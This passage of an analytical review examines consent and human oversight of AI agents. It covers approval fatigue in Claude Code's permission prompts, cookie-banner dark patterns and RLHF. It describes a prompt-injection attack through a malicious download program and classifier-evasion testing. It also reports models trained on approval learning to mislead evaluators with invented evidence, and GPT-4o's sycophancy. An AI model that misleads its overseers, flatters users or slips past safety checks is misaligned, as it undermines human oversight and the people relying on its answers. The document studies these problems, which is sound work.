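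*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, an October 2026 review, reports that GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of consent forms from 15 academic medical centres from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model made the form easier to read, but reviewers rated the model's descriptions of risk lower. None of the form-editing studies in the review showed that patients understood more. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports a survey in which over 80% of participants reported better understanding after reading GPT-4's summaries of cancer trial forms. The Argentinian patients are a reason to discount that figure.

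### Whether valid consent requires understanding

If consent is valid only when people understand everything researchers must tell them, many trials are running without valid consent. Millum and Bromwich call this requirement the standard view and note that few researchers act as if they believe it. They describe an expert panel that agreed on the facts people must understand before joining a biobank, a store of samples for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still missed some of these facts after review and retesting. For several facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them.

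In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) rejects the standard view that it does. He argues that this view treats an ideal as a minimum requirement, makes researchers solely responsible for what participants understand, and would shut down many ethical studies.

Sreenivasan's argument starts from the idea that understanding lets a participant protect her own interests. If an ethics committee has approved a trial, the drug has passed its first phase of testing, and the likely benefits to the participant outweigh the risks, then the trial is in her medical interest whether or not she understands it. He adds that nobody questions an ignorant refusal, so an ignorant agreement to a favourable trial should count as valid too.

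Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that hardly any trials meet these conditions. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually involves extra scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures, which carry risks and help only the research. In the few trials without such procedures, participants who think they are getting treatment are right, so they have no misconception to excuse. This last claim seems too strong, because a patient in such a trial could still believe that a computer had picked the drug to suit her.

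Bromwich's answer about refusals is stronger. A person who refuses without understanding may lose some benefit, but her rights stay as they were. Consent lets other people do things to her that would otherwise wrong her, so it has to meet a higher standard.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill based their account of consent on this permission-giving role. They argue that a patient who consents waives particular rules, such as the rule against cutting people open, for a particular purpose. The doctor has to communicate honestly, in terms the patient can follow and assess, but the patient does not need a complete explanation of the procedure.

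Millum and Bromwich question why disclosure and understanding should cover the same facts. They imagine a drug with four risks, A to D. In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B, mentions both, and warns that there may be others. In the second, she also knows about C but doesn't mention it. The participant understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid only in the first, so a lack of understanding cannot be what makes it invalid in the second.

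They conclude that researchers must disclose facts because withholding them is a way of controlling the decision. Separately, a person needs some understanding to consent to anything. The participant must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. If that last requirement includes knowing that the treatment is an experiment, the therapeutic misconception could still invalidate many consents.

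### Why an overseer needs more

None of these philosophers was writing about AI oversight, so applying their arguments to the programmer is an inference. Sreenivasan's participant can safely be ignorant because a committee has already checked the trial. The programmer is in the committee's position. Sreenivasan's argument would apply to her only if something else, such as a reliable backup, had already made the deletion safe, and then her approval would add little. Refusing without understanding the command can also do harm, since it may leave the server full, but it is usually the less serious mistake when nobody can undo the command.

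Her click lifts a ban on running the command, so Manson and O'Neill's account describes it well enough, but the account does not help her judge whether the command is a good one.

Consent and oversight also differ in Millum and Bromwich's two cases. Suppose that deleting the files will break the payroll system, and the agent either fails to detect this or detects it and leaves it out of its summary. On their view of consent, only the omission would invalidate her permission. As an overseer, she has made a false acceptance either way. An honest agent would not leave the danger out, but if the agent has not detected it, someone or something else has to.

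The person deciding needs to understand only enough to tell which of the agent's commands she should stop and which she should allow. That could be a single fact about payroll or more than she could learn from any screen.

### Ignorance and the capability gap

People often fail to understand because nobody has explained things in a way they can use. In a simulated consent exercise reported in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (2026), only 34.8% of people with an English-only form understood that the cancer treatment could not cure the patient, compared with 60.0% of those with a bilingual form. In Haiti, 80% of research participants passed a comprehension test after a Haitian social worker explained the study in depth with visual props, Katie Mantell reported for SciDev.Net.

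Teaching can fix this kind of ignorance, but it may not close a capability gap. A single patient can face both problems. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania where software reads chest X-rays, in some places without a radiologist, and nobody tells the patients. Telling them would take one sentence, but explaining how the software reached its result is much harder, because even the developers of many such systems cannot interpret them.

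Consent studies provide little evidence about true capability gaps, because the researchers understand randomisation and wrote the questions. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025) reports a more relevant result. People answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, but only about 35% of them correctly answered the one question that required an inference. The scores were almost the same whether they had watched a video or read a form. A single question is weak evidence, and it may have been a bad one. But the programmer's task is mostly inference, because her screen can list the files correctly without showing that deleting them is a mistake.

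### When several checks fail together

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a much wider gap than the programmer's, the one between human institutions and a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. He argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. A citizen can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, for example, with enough effort.

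Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Opaque reasoning is hidden, but people could follow it if they had access to it. His example is COMPAS, a simple statistical model that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer kept the model secret, much as Dun & Bradstreet tried to do with CK's credit assessment. People could not follow incomprehensible reasoning even with full access, so no duty of disclosure could make it understandable.

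When the gap is bounded, one check can make up for another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its leaders, see whether inflation is on target and replace the people in charge. Rost points out that these checks work because legislators, helped by economists, can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Under a radical gap, they cannot assess the explanation or the answers to their questions, and they cannot tell when a sanction is due. The institution then fails on legitimacy, accountability and protection against domination all at once, although Rost treats these as separate tests.

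The programmer can read the log, question the agent or switch it off, but these safeguards depend on her being able to tell a good deletion from a bad one. If she cannot, the log and the answers mean little to her, and she has no reason to switch the agent off.

Rost calls a gap radical when it is wide enough to undermine these mechanisms, so it is partly true by definition that the mechanisms fail under a radical gap. The definition leaves open whether they would fail all at once or one by one as the gap widened. Rost argues that they would fail together, but offers no measurements. He answers the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail democratic standards by showing that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards. This defends the standards, but it does not show that the mechanisms would fail together. He also concedes that several AI systems checking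 one another might change the result.

### Finding out which gap an overseer faces

The programmer's employer could test programmers before and after training, as consent researchers have done with the people they study. The test could plant harmful commands among safe ones and count how many of each the programmers approve. If training brings novices close to the level of experts, they had lacked knowledge. If their scores level off early, the cause could be a capability gap or bad teaching. In consent research, comprehension scores stayed flat for three decades, but a plainer form raised them in Emanuel's trial.

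Comparing junior and senior engineers would help show whether the gap in understanding is bounded. If the seniors catch errors that the juniors miss, it is bounded, and the company can send the hard commands to the seniors. If the seniors do no better than guessing, even with plenty of time and the complete log, more information is unlikely to help anyone.

To test Rost's claim, the employer would need to record which planted errors get past each safeguard. One reviewer could read the log, another could question the agent, and a third could watch the server. If they miss different errors, each check catches some that the others don't. Some overlap is normal because some errors are hard for anyone to catch, but overlap that grew as the agents became more capable would support Rost's claim.

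These tests all require someone who knows the right answer. People can plant only the errors they have thought of, so a programmer who catches every planted error may still miss a mistake that only a more capable system would make. Researchers partly avoid this problem by giving weaker judges questions that stronger judges can already answer. The employer can also wait and see what a command does. This reveals a mistake if payroll fails the next morning, but not if the harm takes years to appear or nobody traces it to the agent.

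## What repeated requests do to attention

A programmer taking a test with planted errors is trying to find them. During ordinary work, she has her own task to finish, and each request from the agent interrupts it. She may be able to spot a bad command but still let it run because she did not read it.

### The cost of looking

Reading a request before agreeing to it takes time, and often isn't worth it. Suppose a request has a chance p of hiding something harmful, the harm would cause a loss of L, and a reviewer has a chance q of noticing the problem and stopping it. If the reviewer's time is worth c, the review is worthwhile only when p × L × q is greater than c.

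In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that the average privacy policy takes ten minutes to read, based on the 75 most popular websites and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. According to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, they also estimated that the average American visited 1,462 websites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. They put the national cost at about $781 billion a year, valuing leisure at a quarter of the average wage and working time at twice the wage.

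That is about $14.50 for each of the 54 billion hours the country would spend reading, or $2.40 a policy. Suppose one policy in a hundred contains a term that would hurt the reader, and she would notice it and leave the site half the time. Reading is then worth the time only if the harm would cost her more than about $480. The yearly total is less certain than the cost of reading a single policy because it depends on how many sites people visit. At McDonald and Cranor's lower bound of 119 sites, a person would spend about 20 hours a year reading.

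Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it. That may be too few to support the argument, made by some legal economists, that a few careful buyers are enough to make sellers offer everyone fair terms (called the "informed minority" hypothesis in a 2009 draft of the study).

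Making the licence more prominent does not help much. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler followed 47,399 households to 81 online software retailers and found that prominence made almost no difference to how many people read the licence. Those who did read it were as likely to buy on one-sided terms as on fair ones. They had incurred c, but q was close to zero because the terms did not affect whether they bought.

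Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch ran the best-known experiment on the subject, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018). They asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictional social network. Three-quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would take at least 15 minutes to read. The terms allowed NameDrop to pass their data to the US National Security Agency and to employers, and required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses. A student whose university suggests a new website has good reason to think the risk is tiny, so skipping the terms was arguably sensible, but it meant agreeing to whatever they contained.

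A programmer who approves an agent's commands may need only ten seconds to read each one, but she may have to do it a hundred times a day, and nearly every command is harmless. Each harmless command gives her a reason to lower her estimate of the chance that the next one is harmful, so a more reliable agent gives her less reason to look. She also spends the time and effort herself, while much of the loss from a harmful command falls on her employer and its customers. Review can therefore be worthwhile for the company but not for her.

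### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic says this led to approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked through many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier, a separate AI check, blocks actions it judges dangerous and allows the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind the change.

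Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

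The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their usual rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people as well.

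The classifier caught most of the dangerous commands that the testers caught, so their reviews add less when it is running. The reviews would have stopped 143 dangerous commands without the classifier, but they stop only 6 that the classifier would have missed. The programmer still spends as long on each prompt, but the reviews prevent about one twenty-fourth as many dangerous commands.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder. But Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and differences between testers would explain some of the decline.

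Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early, before they had much time to tire. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking "allow" and others may not have recognised the danger, and more frequent breaks would not help with either problem.

### A 97% approval rate

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but we can't conclude it from the approval rate without also knowing what share of the prompts deserved approval.

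Two programmers can have the same approval rate even if only one of them reads the prompts. Suppose each answers 1,000 prompts, five of them dangerous, and approves 970. The first reads everything and refuses the five dangerous commands, along with 25 that she would rather handle differently. The second reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, so he will usually approve all five dangerous ones. A reviewer who refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99.5%, and would look more careless than either programmer if judged by approval rate alone.

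Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of single prompts. This may be because people think harder about plans. It may also be because a plan contains more to disagree with and rejecting it is a convenient way to ask for changes.

People's settings are better evidence that they have stopped looking at permission prompts. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These users had decided that the prompts were not worth the interruption, and each skipped prompt removed a chance to catch a bad command.

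### How far to trust the experiment

The testers did not own the files and no customer would suffer, so L was close to zero for them, which implies they had little reason to read carefully. Someone protecting her own company's payroll might do much better. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a working programmer would catch a dangerous command, and it could be too low or too high.

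Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to promote. It reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Clearly dangerous commands are also easy cases for a classifier built to block destructive actions. An earlier version did less well on real incidents, missing 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The experiment also doesn't compare how often the classifier and the testers rejected safe commands, so an overseer who blocked every command would have scored 100%. The classifier is unlikely to have succeeded that way, since the earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

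Some other evidence comes from real use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work. Flagged sessions are also not typical.

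Outside firms did some of the testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past the classifier, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks bypassed, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

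In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant questions. But he objects that 11% of dangerous commands still get through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He also describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. In it, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, but the download program is malicious and steals data.

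His example is also a difficult case for human review. The programmer would see an ordinary download command with an ordinary name, and could read it ten times without learning what the program does. More attention raises q only when the danger is visible in what she reads.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though people in one experiment caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. This recommendation makes more sense if those reviews are rare and the potential losses are large, since both make a careful reading easier to justify.

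### Asking less often

One way to make reviews rare is to combine many small decisions into a larger one. If the agent shows the programmer a plan covering a hundred commands, a single review could prevent harm from any of them. Reading the plan takes longer than reading one command but probably much less time than reading a hundred, so the review is more likely to be worth her time. But a plan short enough to read can omit details she needs to judge it, a problem Nissenbaum calls the transparency paradox, and the agent may depart from the plan after she approves it.

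Software can also answer on the person's behalf. An article in *Communications of the ACM* uses the history of this idea to defend notice-and-choice, the American name for much the same regime as notice-and-consent. The writer led the group behind the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a format released in 2002 that let a browser read a site's privacy policy and compare it with the user's preferences. Websites had little reason to adopt it. In 2010 researchers found that thousands of sites were getting around browsers' P3P controls, and no regulator acted. Do Not Track followed, a simple request that browsers sent to websites, but few websites acted on it.

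A third attempt, Global Privacy Control, sends websites a signal not to sell or share the user's data. California law requires sites to obey it, and the state's attorney general began enforcing the rule in 2022. The writer concludes that notice-and-choice failed partly because it had little enforcement, few automated tools and, in many places, no strong privacy law behind it.

The history supports this explanation of why the tools failed, since websites could ignore the first two without penalty. It does not show that enforcement and automation would have made people's choices well informed. A browser setting reduces c to almost nothing, but the person still has to understand what she is choosing when she sets it. Like Susser's defence of notices, this one relies on laws that forbid some uses of data altogether.

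The programmer's permission rules already answer requests for her, and many users have made theirs so broad that they allow almost anything. A person can refuse all cookies, the small files that sites store on a visitor's device, and lose little, but an agent is useless if she refuses its every command. She needs rules that separate good commands from bad ones, and writing those takes the attention she was trying to save.

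The classifier is supposed to make this distinction for her by inferring what she has agreed to. In most of the earlier version's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. Faden and Beauchamp would say that a user who said "clean up the PR", meaning the pull request, had authorised something, but had not authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history.

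### Four months between cookie banners

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an automated answer to cookie banners as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. People would set their choice once in the browser, and websites would have to respect it. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that large browser makers would have had to offer the setting after four years. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, called the proposal one of the few in the package that would simplify things for consumers.

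The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, rejected the proposal. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising industry, describes intense lobbying in which Google played a central role. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany and France also opposed the proposal and warned of harm to the European economy.

The position that the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 does not require browsers to send a signal or websites to obey one. It keeps cookie banners but adds two rules. A person must be able to refuse with one click, and a site that gets a refusal must wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. Rudl reports that the wait would also follow an acceptance, but Cornelißen and Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*,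 mention a wait only after a refusal.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. Under the Council's text, member states would have 24 months after the law takes effect to put the cookie rules into national law.

If sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again, each could ask someone three times a year even if she always means to refuse. If she regularly visits a hundred such sites, she could face 300 banners a year, compared with 200 under a six-month wait and none if her browser could answer for her. Suppose she accepts by mistake one time in twenty, leaving aside banners designed to make her do so. If an acceptance lasts, she will have agreed to tracking on about 14 of the hundred sites by the end of the year, because each repeated request is another chance for her to accept.

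The Council's list of exemptions may preserve more of people's attention than the wait. Sites would no longer need consent to count their own visitors anonymously, or to measure advertisements matched only to the page on display. This would spare people decisions in which p × L is small. Tracking across websites would still require consent, so the remaining banners would be more likely to concern something that matters.

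### When the system knows and nobody looks

A person can have good reasons not to check a system's proposal and still be wrong on the one occasion when the system has detected a danger. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this situation mathematically. In the model, only the system can detect whether its proposal is safe, and only the human knows how much she cares about each outcome.

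In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors have detected that a shelf bracket is giving way, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The grab is worth 430 points on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. From experience she puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%, so she expects

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49 points.

Because this is above zero, she would let the robot go ahead if it asked her. She would stop it only if she estimated the danger at more than about 34%. The robot loses 100 points for asking and expects her to say yes, so it makes the grab without asking and will probably bring down the stack.

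The robot in this story shares the operator's goals and is not hiding anything for its own benefit. It knows about the danger, and she could have stopped it without losing anything. Tong calls the set of such cases a "slab" of avoidable harm. In each case, a warning would be worth giving if the operator acted on it, but her own estimate of the danger is too low for her to intervene.

The harm disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question then tells the operator that the bracket is broken, and she stops the grab. Tong's robot does not know whether this operator is the kind who would object to a toppled stack, and puts the chance at one half. The gain from the arrangement, averaged over safe and unsafe shelves, is

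0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points.

If the robot asked before every grab, safe or not, she would learn nothing from its question and would still put the danger at 30%. An agent that asks permission for every command has the same problem. Tong does not model fatigue, so the connection to the programmer is an inference, but it suggests that constant requests do harm even before anyone gets tired, because the agent can no longer signal danger by asking.

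Suppose the programmer's agent issues 100,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. If it asks about every command, one question in a thousand concerns a real danger. Now suppose it asks only about commands that a classifier flags, and that the classifier catches 89% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flags 0.4% of the safe ones. (The two rates come from different Anthropic tests, so the result is only a rough guide.) The programmer gets about 490 questions, of which 89, or 18%, concern a real danger. She has far fewer questions to read and far more reason to read each one, but the other 11 dangerous commands run without her being asked.

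Tong also considers what happens when the same situation recurs. The operator can learn from accidents, since a bad shelf produces a visible spill or collapse nine times in ten. Or the robot can keep asking when it finds a hazard, even though she ignores its first question, until she learns what its questions mean, which takes only one round in the model. Learning from accidents works better for a warehouse that can tolerate a few dropped boxes than for a company with one set of payroll records.

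The solution depends on the robot reading its sensors correctly and having the same goals as the operator. A robot that has not detected a danger will not ask about it, and a programmer who had learned to expect a question whenever there was danger would take its silence to mean that the command was safe.

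## How the reviewed party shapes the approval

Unlike Tong's robot, many parties that ask for approval have something to gain from a yes that the person giving it would regret. A website can earn more from a visitor who accepts tracking, and AI developers train their models to give answers that people rate highly. Website owners and AI developers can both count approvals, try different ways of asking, and keep whatever gets the most.

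The number of approvals can rise because more of the proposals deserve approval, or because the person deciding accepts more of the ones that don't. Suppose that 60% of an agent's proposals are good, and that the programmer approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. She approves 66% of the total. Then the developer finds a style of summary that leads her to approve 50% of the bad proposals and changes nothing else. Her approval rate rises to 74%, but the share of her approvals that go to good proposals drops from 82% to 73%. If the developer keeps selecting for approval, the rate can go on rising while becoming less informative about the agent.

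### Ticked boxes and missing buttons

On consent, the best evidence comes from cookie banners. Critics use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that steers people into a choice they might not otherwise make.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments in which 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website saw different versions of a cookie banner. A banner in the bottom left corner got a response from 37.1% of visitors, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. Changing the wording or adding a link to the privacy policy made little difference.

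The largest effect came from ticking the boxes in advance. When the banner listed types of cookies or individual companies with every box already ticked, about 30% of visitors on mobile devices and 10% on desktops accepted them all. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did. Most people ignored the banner. Among those who accepted or declined every type of cookie, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites, gave the researchers data from about three million users, in which the corresponding rates were 98.84% and 5.59%.

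Someone who presses "submit" on a consent notice without touching the boxes has agreed to whatever the designer selected, so the resulting acceptance rate doesn't measure how many visitors want tracking. When Utz and colleagues offered two plain buttons, "accept" and "decline", more people accepted than declined. Depending on the design, the website's operator could therefore report that almost everyone who answered wanted tracking, that a majority did, or that almost nobody did.

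Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, used a browser extension to show consent pop-ups in eight designs to 40 people in the United States as they browsed normally. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes or the companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came through a computer science mailing list, so they probably understood the pop-ups better than most people. Even so, when the researchers showed them a record of their answers, 11 disagreed at least somewhat that it matched their ideal settings. The most common explanation for a mismatch was the pop-up's design.

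The team also scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and examined 680 that used one of five common consent tools. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 56.2% pre-ticked optional boxes. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: a clear act of consent, a refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes. Quantcast, which supplies one of the tools, had earlier announced that over 90% of users consented. In the scan, about three-quarters of the sites using its tool failed at least one condition.

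### After the fines

Regulators eventually fined Google €150 million for putting its option to refuse behind another button, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023). *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) reports that some websites in France added a "reject" button almost immediately after the regulator's ruling on 31 December 2021, while others waited until Google announced its own redesign the following April. The Spanish regulator has handled 74 cookie cases, the most of any country in the study, with fines of about €37 million. The study concludes that regulators' activity measurably affects compliance, though it does not fully separate this effect from other differences between countries.

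By 2025, visitors from the EU could opt out on 94.9% of the banners on EU websites and 88.9% of those on other websites, according to *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025). These are the highest figures in any of the studies it compares. They aren't exactly comparable with those from the 2019 scan, because opting out may still take more clicks than accepting.

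*Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86% of the banners with a "reject" option still used visual cues to favour "accept". Colour probably influences people less than a pre-ticked box does, but its effect can still be large. In an experiment by Utz and colleagues, highlighting the button on a banner that offered only "accept" raised clicks on mobile devices from 39.2% to 50.8%.

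### Training a model on approval

The programmer's thumbs-up feeds a similar process. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, while limiting how far it drifts from its original behaviour. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, the scores won't separate them either.

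In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes people worse at spotting a model's errors. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Another wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests.

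The researchers trained the reading model once on ratings of similar arguments and once on general preferences from a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. A pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
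|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct answers. After it, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

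The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, but they were less likely to notice an error. A visitor who clicks past a ticked box, by contrast, could have noticed it by looking.

### A story cut short

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a less alarming explanation for the reading results. The training software had cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not check answers and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

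Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes and cut the stories again, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. The older model or its prompt may therefore have contributed to the first result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

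The programming result has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's side, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. In the reply, Wen's side defends the reading set-up as realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long source either, and notes that popular training software commonly cuts inputs.

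Both sides agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but it is now weak evidence that ordinary training produces such models. The rerun also suggests that the danger is greatest when the evaluator cannot check answers against the facts. When the reward model had the full story, the model being trained could earn a higher score by being right. A rater who is less capable than the system is more like the reward model that was not given the story, because she has to judge arguments she cannot check. That comparison is an inference, and nobody in the dispute tested it.

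### Rewarding agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes or implies, even when it is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

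The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a poor safeguard because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, which was what the training had pushed the model towards.

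*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how a mild bias among raters can become a strong one in a model. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the programmer tells a model, wrongly, that nobody uses a folder. Before training, the model agrees 30% of the time and otherwise corrects her. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into scores, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

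ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The model agrees 49% of the time at β = 2 and 76% of the time at β = 5, although the raters' preference stays at 60%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and decreased it on the others, so human feedback can also teach a model to correct people.

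Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that matches it. They have not tested this. If they are right, the programmer's ratings are among the riskier kinds of feedback, since she rates replies to her own requests.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

A rule that requires proof of intent would catch a designer who moves the "reject" button to a second page, because the designer can usually explain why. The rule would miss flattery that a model learns in training. OpenAI's model learned to flatter people even though the company did not want this and its guidelines discouraged it.

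The difference is smaller when a web company tests twenty banners and keeps the most successful one, because nobody there needs to know why it works. Nouwens and colleagues could not tell whether websites had chosen their unlawful settings, followed their suppliers' advice or failed to update old software. They quote a draft US bill that would have avoided this problem by banning large online services from designing interfaces with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices.

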